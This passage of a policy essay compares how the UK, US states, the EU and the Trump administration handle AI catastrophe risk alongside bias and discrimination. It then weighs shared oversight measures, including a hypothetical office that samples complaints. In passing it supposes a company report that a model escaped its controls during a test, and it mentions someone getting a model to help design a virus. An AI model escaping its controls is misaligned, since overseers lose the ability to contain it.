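The critics' best example comes from Britain. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wanted the institute to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institute created largely out of fear of catastrophe had dropped one of the critics' main concerns. However, its new priorities included present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse, so ministers had put security ahead of fairness, but not necessarily future harms ahead of present ones. Without the fear of catastrophe, the government might also never have set up an institute that could study bias.

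American states have mostly added laws about catastrophe to laws about discrimination. On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that makes developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two days later, state rules against discrimination by hiring software took effect. New York's governor signed a similar law on powerful models that December, and New York City had required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He said the bill was too broad. The legislature had passed both that bill and the one on powerful models, so a shortage of attention doesn't explain the veto.

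The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk in a single law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with risky uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators kept those rules and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders’ briefing* describes this as part of a wider deregulatory push that also threatens climate and labour protections. It looks as if one cause has displaced the other, since the rules that protect people from biased software would have to wait. But the Commission's stated aim was to simplify the rules for business, not to shift attention to catastrophic risks.

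In Washington, the politicians who turned against fairness work were often hostile to safety work too. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which covered both, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In April Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, the kind that biased software usually causes. His administration's AI plan in July called for removing references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidelines on AI risk. Opposition to diversity programmes and regulation explains these decisions better than fear of extinction.

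### Measures that could serve both aims

Audits, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection have supporters in both AI safety and AI ethics, though not in equal numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers meant to bridge the two fields, 13 of 38 safety papers discussed this kind of public oversight, but only one of 21 ethics papers did.

The same measure can also work better for one aim than for the other. A court can make a company compensate people whom its software wrongly accused, but no company could pay for a global disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against one. Whistleblower laws protect only people who report the dangers those laws cover. California's law protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than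 $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovered a fraud score like the Dutch one would have to rely on other laws, because that score harmed its victims one at a time.

A government office could cover both kinds of harm by collecting complaints from the public about automated decisions and reports from AI companies about dangerous failures. One wrongful benefit cut looks like an ordinary mistake, so the office would have to combine complaints from many towns to see that the same program caused the cuts. But a single company report that a model escaped its controls during a test could be enough for the office to warn other developers before the same thing happens to them.

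Now suppose the office receives 5,000 complaints and 50 company reports a year. Its staff could examine 1,000 complaints if they did nothing else, and each company report takes as long as ten complaints. If they examine every company report, they can still examine 500 complaints, or one in ten. A random tenth is enough to reveal a widespread fault, because if one faulty program caused 250 of the complaints, about 25 would be in the sample. Sampling would work poorly for the company reports, because examining only a tenth of them would leave a 90% chance of missing the most important one.

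The two aims still conflict over how much to make public. Claimants need to know which program harmed them so that they can challenge its decisions, but publishing how someone got a model to help design a virus could teach others to do it. The office could publish its findings on complaints and keep some company reports confidential, although confidentiality would also help companies hide their failures.

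Staff time is the harder problem. Once the office finds the faulty program, it can order the agency to correct all 250 cases. But 4,500 complaints would go unexamined, and some of the people who filed them will have suffered from an error that affected nobody else. If the state owes each of them an answer, sampling isn't enough. To examine every complaint as well as every company report, the office would need five and a half times as many staff.
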